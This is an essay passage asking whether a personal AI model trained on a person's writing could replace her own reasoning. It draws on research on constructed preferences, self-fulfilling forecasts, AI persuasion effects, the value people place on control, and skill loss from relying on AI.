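Economists traditionally assumed that a person has a complete ranking of her options, and that any fair way of asking will reveal it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews two decades of experiments that count against this assumption. In one, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to people at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair, the first bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

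The players chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the first bet reversed their preference when pricing, asking more for the second.

This probably happens because a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the 79 chips they could win and don't adjust enough for the poor odds. When they choose, they pay more attention to the odds. In a later study, replacing money with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners cut these reversals from 41% to 24%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and listed thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted in their experiments. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

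A model that had learned this pattern could still correctly forecast that a particular player would choose the first bet and put a higher price on the second. But it could not identify which bet she really prefers, because she may have no preference apart from those two answers. The same problem arises with public policy. When researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% would choose that programme.

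Some views are settled before anyone asks about them, as when a woman has been a pacifist for thirty years. But Slovic thinks people construct their preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. An owner would most like her model to extrapolate on questions of this kind.

A defender of the redundancy argument could fairly reply that a considered view is the one a person holds after noticing and removing such inconsistencies. But the player can remove hers by changing either her choice or her price, and which one she changes may depend on how someone points out the conflict. Slovic quotes a suggestion he made with two colleagues that people who design surveys of environmental values should work as architects, who help build those values, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover values that already exist.

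### A long weekend of deliberation

Bets are a small matter, and people might have firmer views about politics once they have thought carefully. James Fishkin's deliberative polls test how careful thought affects political opinions. The organisers survey a random sample of people, then bring them together for several days. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the original survey.

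More than 500 registered American voters took part in one such poll, America in One Room, in Texas in September 2019. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country permanently fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. Among the Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The organisers also surveyed a control group that did not attend, to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news.

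Changes of this size show that a model can't safely infer someone's considered view from her present one, but the considered view may still have been settled in advance. If the same Republicans would have moved the same way at any fair-minded event, a good model could have forecast the change. It is harder to know whether each voter would have reached the same view with a different small group or a different expert on stage. A voter who repeated the weekend would be influenced by the first one, but organisers can compare small groups with similar members. If groups that received the same papers moved in different directions by more than chance would explain, their members' conclusions probably depended partly on who else was in their group.

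### When reflection could have gone another way

The most ambitious plan to forecast considered views covers all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that programmers give a superintelligent AI the goal of working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and of acting where those wishes agree. He starts with one man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B. This is a forecast of Fred's considered view, though one so short that nobody would normally notice making it.

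Longer forecasts are less reliable, and Yudkowsky suggests three terms for the problems. An extrapolation has "spread" when its result is unpredictable, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It has "muddle" when Fred contradicts himself, for example if he wouldn't want the banana when he got it but would complain if he didn't get it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. Where people's futures depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open. The plan therefore needs a fair amount of agreement between the different ways people might develop.

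In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a person's reasoning about values would always lead to one settled conclusion. He examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He had been inclined to accept it, but it requires some way of saying which idealised version counts. A man might, for example, meet a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start work as a doctor in Delaware, move there with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. Had he met somebody else, he might now value other things. Carlsmith suspects that some of this influence of chance would persist under better conditions. Two versions of a person who eventually read all the same books could still disagree because they had read them in a different order.

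One solution is to use whatever method of reflection the person favours now. But she may be torn about that as well, and this would put her opinions about method beyond criticism. Another is to use the method that her idealised self would favour, which is circular. It is also too easy a test to pass, because someone brainwashed into a cause will usually approve of whatever brought him to it. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that turns altruists into egoists. An altruist with an accurate forecast might know for certain that the novel would convert him, and still have to decide whether his converted self would be seeing more clearly or less.

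The argument has limits, and Carlsmith accepts most of them. Different methods may converge more than he fears. Even if they don't, hardly any of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Yudkowsky similarly wanted people's distant future selves to have more power to say "stop" than to say "do this". An owner could likewise give more weight to her model's warnings that she would regret something than to its recommendations. The argument is also limited to values. On a factual question, such as whether a bridge will hold, if two engineers disagree because they read the same reports in a different order, at least one of them has made a mistake.

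### An example with two arguments

Suppose a woman has no opinion on whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die, and has yet to hear two arguments. One friend, who has watched a parent die in pain, will argue for a change in the law. Another, who works with disabled people, will argue that some of them would feel pressure to die. Her view is measured from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly in favour) and starts at 0. Each argument moves her view by 4 points, or by only 2 if it goes against the side she is already on.

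If the first friend rings first, she moves to +4 and then back to +2, so she ends up in favour. If the second friend rings first, she moves to −4 and then to −2, so she ends up against. In both cases she has heard the same two arguments and given each some weight.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first friend rings first. A model with perfect knowledge of how she thinks should forecast a 70% chance that she ends up in favour. If it answered "in favour", it would be wrong three times in ten on questions like this one. Training it on more of her writing would not improve its accuracy, because nothing she has written determines which friend rings first.

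If the dispute is about a fact, such as how often patients come under pressure, the effect of order is a bias, and her real considered view is that the arguments balance. An ideal reasoner who updates on evidence would get the same result in either order. If she starts at even odds, and one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4 while the other divides them by 4, she ends at even odds. It is less convincing to call the effect a bias if the dispute is about how much weight to give the two friends' concerns. A woman who has just heard how someone's mother died may see the second argument differently, and if Carlsmith is right, there may be no standard outside her own attitudes by which that is a mistake.

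### Simulating the thinking

A defender of the redundancy argument can answer that the model should be used to simulate the person's thinking, not just to predict the conclusion. Yudkowsky described something like this, a detailed model of each person's mind used to estimate what the person would think after receiving new knowledge and having a year to consider it. Such a model could simulate the woman's deliberation a hundred times, varying the order of the calls, and she might come out in favour in about 70 runs. She would learn more from this than from deliberating herself, since she can only deliberate once and might never learn that a phone call had decided the outcome.

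But this probably doesn't skip the reasoning. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no rain, a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess, and reasoning seems more like chess. If the program goes through the arguments one by one, and its result depends on how it assesses them, the reasoning has taken place outside her head. Similarly, a firm that sends its accounts to an outside bookkeeper still needs bookkeeping, though it may no longer need its own bookkeeper. The woman still saves her two weeks, and she gets a record of the arguments that she can inspect, unlike the juror, who had only a forecast of her verdict.

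A program that needs less computation might predict from her age, religion and party that she will end up in favour. This skips the reasoning, but it can only be reliable in certain cases. In some, the question has a right answer that any careful person would find, as in arithmetic, so the program can find it by another route. In others, the details of her thinking make little difference to her conclusion. Such shortcuts should therefore work worst on the questions where her own thinking matters most to the result.

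Yudkowsky himself raised two worries about simulation. A simulation detailed enough to be accurate might become a person, in which case the owner would have avoided the work by creating someone else to do it. He also thought people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated selves for them. Otherwise, their extrapolated selves might one day answer that asking is the only method they know. A faithful simulation of a woman who always consults her model would show her consulting it, and would have no reasoning of hers to reproduce.

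### Telling someone what she will decide

So far, the forecast has been kept from the person it is about. The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960) that a prediction has a different status for that person than for an observer. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a man's brain and calculates that he will order tea. If the man's beliefs are reflected in the state of his brain, believing the prediction would change his brain and make the description out of date. The scientist could allow for this and make a prediction that would be correct if the man believed it, but it might be incorrect if he didn't.

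MacKay concluded that the man is not unconditionally bound to believe any such prediction before he makes up his mind. An onlooker who doesn't tell him the prediction may be right to believe it, but the man would not be wrong to refuse to believe it. MacKay thought this would be true even if brains were as mechanical as clocks.

MacKay's argument is strongest for a full description of the brain, since any new belief must alter some detail of it. It is weaker for a simple prediction, such as that a man will order tea. If he has ordered tea every morning for forty years and doesn't care what anybody predicts, the prediction is correct whether or not he believes it, and he would be wrong to reject it. The argument therefore gives someone grounds to reject a forecast of her conclusion only if hearing the forecast could change that conclusion.

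### Announcements that make themselves true

Economists had already encountered the same problem in predictions about groups of people. If a forecaster announces that the price of wheat will be high, farmers may grow more of it, and the price may be low. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls published the same year, argued that a public prediction can still be correct even if people react to it, which some social scientists had thought impossible.

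Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains their result. Let R(p) be what happens if the forecaster announces p. The announcement is correct if R(p) = p. At least one correct announcement exists if the quantities stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The general proof uses a theorem from topology, but the proof for a single probability between 0 and 1 is simple. If the forecaster announces 0, the result can't be lower than the announcement, and if she announces 1, it can't be higher. So R(p) − p is zero or above when p = 0 and zero or below when p = 1. Since it never jumps, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

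Suppose a woman is wondering whether moving abroad would be good for her, and she dislikes being predictable. If her model announces that her credence will be p, her credence becomes 0.9 − 0.5p. An announcement of 0.8 moves her to 0.5, and an announcement of 0.5 moves her to 0.65. The announcement is correct only when p = 0.9 − 0.5p, so the model can still predict her credence correctly by announcing 0.6, even though she reacts against its predictions.

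No announcement works for a contrarian who has to say yes or no. If the model announces yes he says no, and if it announces no he says yes. Announcing probabilities may not help either. If he says no whenever the announced chance of yes is at least 50%, and yes whenever it is lower, his actual chance of saying yes is always 0 or 1 and never equals the announcement. His reaction jumps, so the 1954 result doesn't apply to him. (Votes come in whole numbers too, but in an election with millions of voters the jumps are too small to matter.)

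Even when a correct announcement exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it because, as Palacio-Vera points out, she would have to know exactly how people react, including how far they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. By contrast, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate predictions are always possible, however much they influence events, but that they are often undesirable.

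That could happen with a personal model. Suppose the woman thinking of moving abroad would have reached a credence of 0.75 without hearing a forecast, and the only announcement that comes true is 0.6. No single number can then correctly forecast both the credence she would have reached on her own and the one she will reach after the announcement. If an owner believes whatever her model announces, R(p) = p, and every announcement comes true. Palacio-Vera describes something similar in groups made up entirely of "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. If they fully believe a public forecast, it can be correct even when no correct private forecast exists. His example is a bank run.

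### What people do when they see a forecast

Research on elections suggests that people tend to go along with a forecast rather than resist it. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls, and showed no sign of sympathy for parties that were losing. But those voters were learning about other people's opinions, whereas an owner would be seeing a forecast of their own.

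Film and shopping websites predict their users' opinions whenever they show a personalised rating. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether seeing such predictions changes people's ratings in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In one experiment, people saw a prediction of how much they would like a television programme before watching it. For some groups the prediction was an arbitrary 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five, and those shown the higher figure rated the programme more highly. In another, people rated jokes until the system could make real predictions of their taste, and the researchers then raised or lowered some of these before displaying them. Each one-star change in the prediction moved people's ratings by about a third of a star.

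A joke is a good test case because someone who has just read it can tell without help whether it was funny. The influence could be greater when people are less sure of their opinions, though an effect of a third of a star in a laboratory doesn't show that the influence would last.

Research on choice blindness has tested weightier opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey of moral statements. After people answered, a hidden flap reversed the meaning of two statements, so they seemed to have taken the opposite side. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. In a similar study during the Swedish election campaign of 2010, people noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers. After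 discussing them, 48% were willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, though opinion polls put the share of such voters at 10% at most.

These people were deceived about what they had already said, whereas a personal model predicts what its owner will say. The similarity is still worrying, because in both cases a person is shown a position as her own and finds reasons for it. An owner who reads a forecast and soon thinks of good arguments for it can't tell from that alone whether she would have reached that position by herself.

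Writing assistants can influence their users without claiming to speak for them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

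Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and fracking in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). In two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias. Reading similar arguments as ordinary text had a smaller effect. Warning people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, did not remove the shift.

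A personal model might influence its owner more than these assistants did, because she expects it to agree with her and may be less wary. But it might also have less scope to change her views, because its forecast starts from them, whereas the researchers chose their assistants' opinions. No experiment described here shows which effect is larger.

### Why a persuasive forecast looks accurate

If people tend to move towards a forecast, it will look more accurate than it is. In the joke experiment, suppose someone would have given a joke 2 stars, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If her rating moves by a third of the difference, she gives it about 2.7. The system then seems to have missed by 1.3 stars instead of 2, although it was no better at predicting her taste.

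The effect can be larger when the answer is yes or no. Let a be the share of questions on which a model's forecast matches the conclusion its owner would have reached without seeing it. Let s be the share of the remaining questions on which seeing the forecast brings her round to it. If a correct forecast never puts her off, the match rate she observes is

a + (1 − a)s

A model that would match her 60% of the time without influencing her, but persuades her in half of the remaining cases, appears to match her 80% of the time. Persuasion can therefore make a worse model score higher than a better one. A model that guesses at random between yes and no, but persuades her in 70% of the cases where it is wrong, scores 85%, while a model that is right about her 80% of the time and never influences her scores 80%. A company that chose its models by how often users ended up agreeing with announced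 forecasts would choose the random guesser, perhaps without intending to manipulate anybody.

The owner won't be able to correct the figure from memory. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people who learn that an event has happened think it was more likely than they would have said beforehand. If something similar is true of people's own opinions, an owner who comes to agree with a forecast will probably feel that she was always going to agree.

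The owner can measure the influence by having the software show her a random half of the forecasts and hide the rest until she has made up her mind. If the model matches her on 80% of the questions where she saw the forecast and 60% of those where she didn't, the formula gives s = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Some of that influence may be harmless, because a forecast might persuade her with a good argument that she would be glad to have heard. She could find out how much by having the software show some forecasts with their arguments and others without. If the forecasts without arguments persuade her just as often, the arguments aren't changing her mind.

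## What people gain from reasoning for themselves

An owner who runs these tests can learn how accurate her model is and how much it sways her. To decide whether to rely on it, she also needs some idea of the process value. Nobody has measured that value directly, but economists have measured what people will pay to keep control of a decision, and other researchers have measured how people's abilities change when a machine does the work.

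### What people pay to stay in charge

People who refuse to delegate often lose money as a result. They may value making the decision themselves, or they may overrate their own ability. Two experiments published in 2014 separate these explanations.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) ran an experiment in which success did not depend on skill, so nobody could be overconfident about theirs. One participant, the principal, began with the right to run a project and could hand that right to another, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and then chose how much effort to pay for. More effort cost more and raised the chance of success, so that an effort of 50 gave a 50% chance and an effort of 60 gave a 60% chance.

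Each principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand him the project. At exactly that effort, she should have been indifferent between the gamble of running the project herself and the gamble of letting him run it. She did not have to guess what he would do, because she kept the project if his effort fell short. Later the researchers showed her both gambles again, without mentioning projects or agents, and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. If being in charge had no value of its own, she should have valued them equally. On average, principals valued the gamble from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control, so they had been giving up that much to stay in charge.

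Bartling and colleagues found this in most participants and across ten different sets of payoffs. Participants valued control more when the stakes were higher and when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. The second result counts against the expectation that people will hand decisions to a personal model because its goals match theirs.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, accounted for overconfidence by measuring it. Participants looked briefly at logic questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. With their estimates shown on screen, they then chose repeatedly between $20 if they got one of their own questions right and $20 if the partner got one of his right. Someone who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%, but still bet on herself, gave up $2 on average by her own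 estimates. Overconfidence could not explain that choice, because the 60% would already reflect it.

Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had only wanted money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to do it. In the 2012 version of the paper, Owens and colleagues compared participants with people whose beliefs were accurate, and attributed about two-thirds of the extra bets to overconfidence and one-third to a taste for control. That taste varied a great deal. The most common amount participants would give up for control was zero, more than a quarter would give up something, and some preferred to have their money depend on somebody else.

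Both experiments measured a wish to be in charge rather than a wish to think, and the principals had very little to think about, so it would be a mistake to treat 15% of the stakes as an owner's process value. An owner who reads her model's forecast and clicks "accept" is still in charge, and perhaps that click would satisfy most of the wish the experiments found. The experiments also leave out anything she might gain in understanding or skill, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If it were 15%, no model would be accurate enough for her on any question where the effort of thinking amounted to less than 15% of the stakes, which would include most of the important decisions in her life.

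### Handing choices to a machine

People are reluctant to hand decisions over to software or to other people. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), the same participants decided separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human one. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a preference for making one's own decisions.

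*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar result in a game where a group had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose or programmed agents to play for them. Most members still said afterwards that they would prefer to play the game themselves, possibly because some had gained much less than others.

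A few experiments have used a very simple personal model, software fitted to the participant's own choices. *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a short summary by the Swiss economics institute TWI Kreuzlingen of research with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, describes the most relevant one. People could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. From the start, most were happy to delegate to one that always picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer would delegate to one that tried to predict their choice from their previous ones. When a choice paid nothing, people became more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated them, but not the other one. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with its choices as the main reason.

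The summary gives no percentages, so the difference may be small, but it makes sense. Someone might hand a choice to an adviser who is better than she is, and see little point in handing it to one who is only as good. But choosing a lottery takes seconds, so a copy saves hardly any effort, and people might value it more if it saved them two weeks.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used a language model instead of a formula. They analysed 267 American adults, who each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in 13 similar problems. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of a person's later choices when given their earlier choices and 71% when given their instructions, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices predicted later choices as well as the instructions did. Participants seem to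 have had trouble putting their preferences into words, because instructions written by an AI in the same position predicted about as well as choices did. This matters for personal models built from essays and notes, which mostly contain what a person has managed to put into words.

Ellis and Huang then asked participants which of the two AI agents should act for them. Participants could not choose to act for themselves, so their answers contain no control premium. They greatly overestimated the difference in accuracy between the agents, and picked the better one about as often as if they had chosen at random. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), participants chose from lists of lotteries that an algorithm had selected and ordered to suit either their own estimated preferences or the platform. After ten rounds with each algorithm, they could pay to raise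 their chance of getting the better one. For every extra dollar it would have gained them, they offered only 15 cents more. If people are this bad at judging what a personalised algorithm is worth to them when choosing lotteries, an owner's feeling that her model understands her is probably weak evidence that it does.

### People who would rather not choose

There is also good evidence on the other side. In *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) ran a large experiment on why people insist on making their own choices. Participants were more willing to give up a choice when they were less sure what they would choose, apparently because this spared them from having to decide.

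The owner of a personal model will be most tempted to hand over the questions she is undecided about. Those are the questions on which she has the most thinking left to do, and she may not yet have a settled conclusion for the model to predict.

People delegate readily in some business settings too. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found that between 45% and 86% of participants let an algorithm set their prices, and that significantly more did so when they could override it. Even a limited right to override may be enough. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could, unless they could slightly adjust the result. A defender of the redundancy argument could reply that a small "edit" button would therefore overcome most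 of the resistance, which is probably true for many decisions.

But lotteries and prices don't represent the range of things people think about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people are reluctant to let machines make moral decisions that affect others, and that concerns about identity can influence how much autonomy they will accept in an AI. A shopkeeper who lets software set her prices might still refuse to let it decide whether her father should move into a nursing home.

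### What happens to ability

Willingness to pay is also an unreliable measure if people don't notice what they are losing. Someone could stop reasoning for themselves, become worse at it, and still be content.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using AI affects learning in "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), a randomised trial with 52 software developers. The developers learned a programming library, a set of ready-made code, that was new to them. Some could use an AI assistant while learning, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those who had used AI scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and showed no statistically significant gain in speed. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average developer who had learned without AI did better than about 77% of those who had learned with it.

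How people used the assistant may have mattered more than whether they had one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that Shen and Tamkin later reviewed recordings of the developers' screens. Developers who engaged with the material tended to keep their learning, while those who let the AI do the work learned less. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may have used it in better ways.

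In a trial of 211 people, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without AI. That is enough to lift an average person above about 61% of those who had no assistant. Most of the gain remained a week later. It went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. This comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, but its result is in the same direction.

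In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI assistance improved performance while people had it but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations after it was taken away. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay. It significantly improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much people knew afterwards, so the quality of the essays was a misleading guide to how much the assisted writers had learned.

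"Your Brain on ChatGPT", which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025 before peer review, is the most famous study in this area and one of the weakest. They recorded the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of its members had trouble quoting from an essay they had just finished. Lower connectivity may only mean that the task was easier, though newspapers reported that AI was rotting people's brains. The claim of a lasting effect depends on a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Only 18 people came back for it, and two education researchers, Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, objected that the comparison group had already practised writing unaided three times. The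 trouble with quoting is more persuasive than the brain recordings.

None of these experiments on ability used a personal model. They also tested whether people pick up a new skill, whereas someone with enough writing to train a model on has usually been reasoning for decades. The nearest evidence on losing an existing skill comes from medicine. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research on doctors using AI during endoscopy, which found that repeatedly deferring to it can make them worse at diagnosis without it. Studies of programming, writing and problem-solving have found a difference between asking for an answer and asking for help in finding one. That difference seems likely to apply to personal models too, and an owner who asks her model what she would conclude is asking for an answer.

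### Adopting answers unchecked

Shaw and Nave also ran experiments on whether people check what an AI tells them. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

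People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong they followed it about four times in five. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", as opposed to deliberately handing over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator.

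"Four times in five" makes people sound more gullible than they were, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was wrong is a better measure of the harm. Surrender was not a bad policy overall either. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's record, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, since 31.5 + 0.36 × (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 45.8. The researchers had to tell the chatbot to be wrong half the time to produce their result. They accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, and a defender of the redundancy argument would say that she recommends only this.

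Paying attention helped people reject the chatbot's wrong answers, but not enough to match people working without it. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who got neither the money nor the feedback. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. People with the same incentives were right 64% of the time on a puzzle they had to do without the chatbot.

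An owner would find it harder than these participants did to catch the AI's mistakes. Anyone can verify the answer to a puzzle, but she would have no immediate way to tell that a forecast of her considered view was wrong. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its mistakes, and an owner has special reason to trust a model of herself. The most serious problem is that the chatbot's mistakes were hard to spot because people were inclined to make them too. A model trained on a woman's writing will have picked up her habitual mistakes, and she is the person least likely to notice them.

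### Who would notice the model's mistakes

These results suggest a problem for anyone who accepts the redundancy argument and acts on it for years. An owner notices her model's mistakes mostly by thinking about a question herself and disagreeing with its answer. If she stops thinking, she also stops giving the model new material, so its answers get worse while she becomes less able to check them.

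Suppose she puts 100 questions a year to a model that matches her considered view on 90 of them, and that she catches 42% of its mistakes, like the paid participants. She notices about four mistakes and misses about six. Suppose that some years later the match rate has slipped to 80%, because her circumstances have changed and she has given the model no new reasoning about them. She is out of practice and catches only 20% of its mistakes, like the unpaid participants. She still notices four, but now she misses sixteen. Judging by the mistakes she sees, the model is as good as it ever was. (The match rates are invented, and no experiment has followed anyone for years.)

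One reply is that people have always chosen which skills to keep. When calculators became cheap, many teachers feared that children would forget how to do arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that, except in the fourth grade, average pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons improved slightly at arithmetic on paper. Someone with an AI trained on her thinking could likewise let it deal with insurance policies and keep thinking for herself about politics and her children.

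The reply shows that the decline in the example is avoidable. But the pupils who did well with calculators were still having arithmetic lessons. A calculator also stays correct whether or not its user practises arithmetic, whereas a personal model depends on its owner's reasoning because it has to predict where that reasoning would lead now.

She could deal with this by working out one question in ten before looking at the model's answer. That would take a tenth of the effort of reasoning about everything, and it would give her practice, a fair check on the match rate and something new for the model to learn from. She should let the software pick the questions at random. If Dykstra and colleagues are right about when people give up a choice, she would otherwise tend to keep the questions she had nearly settled and hand over the ones she found hard.
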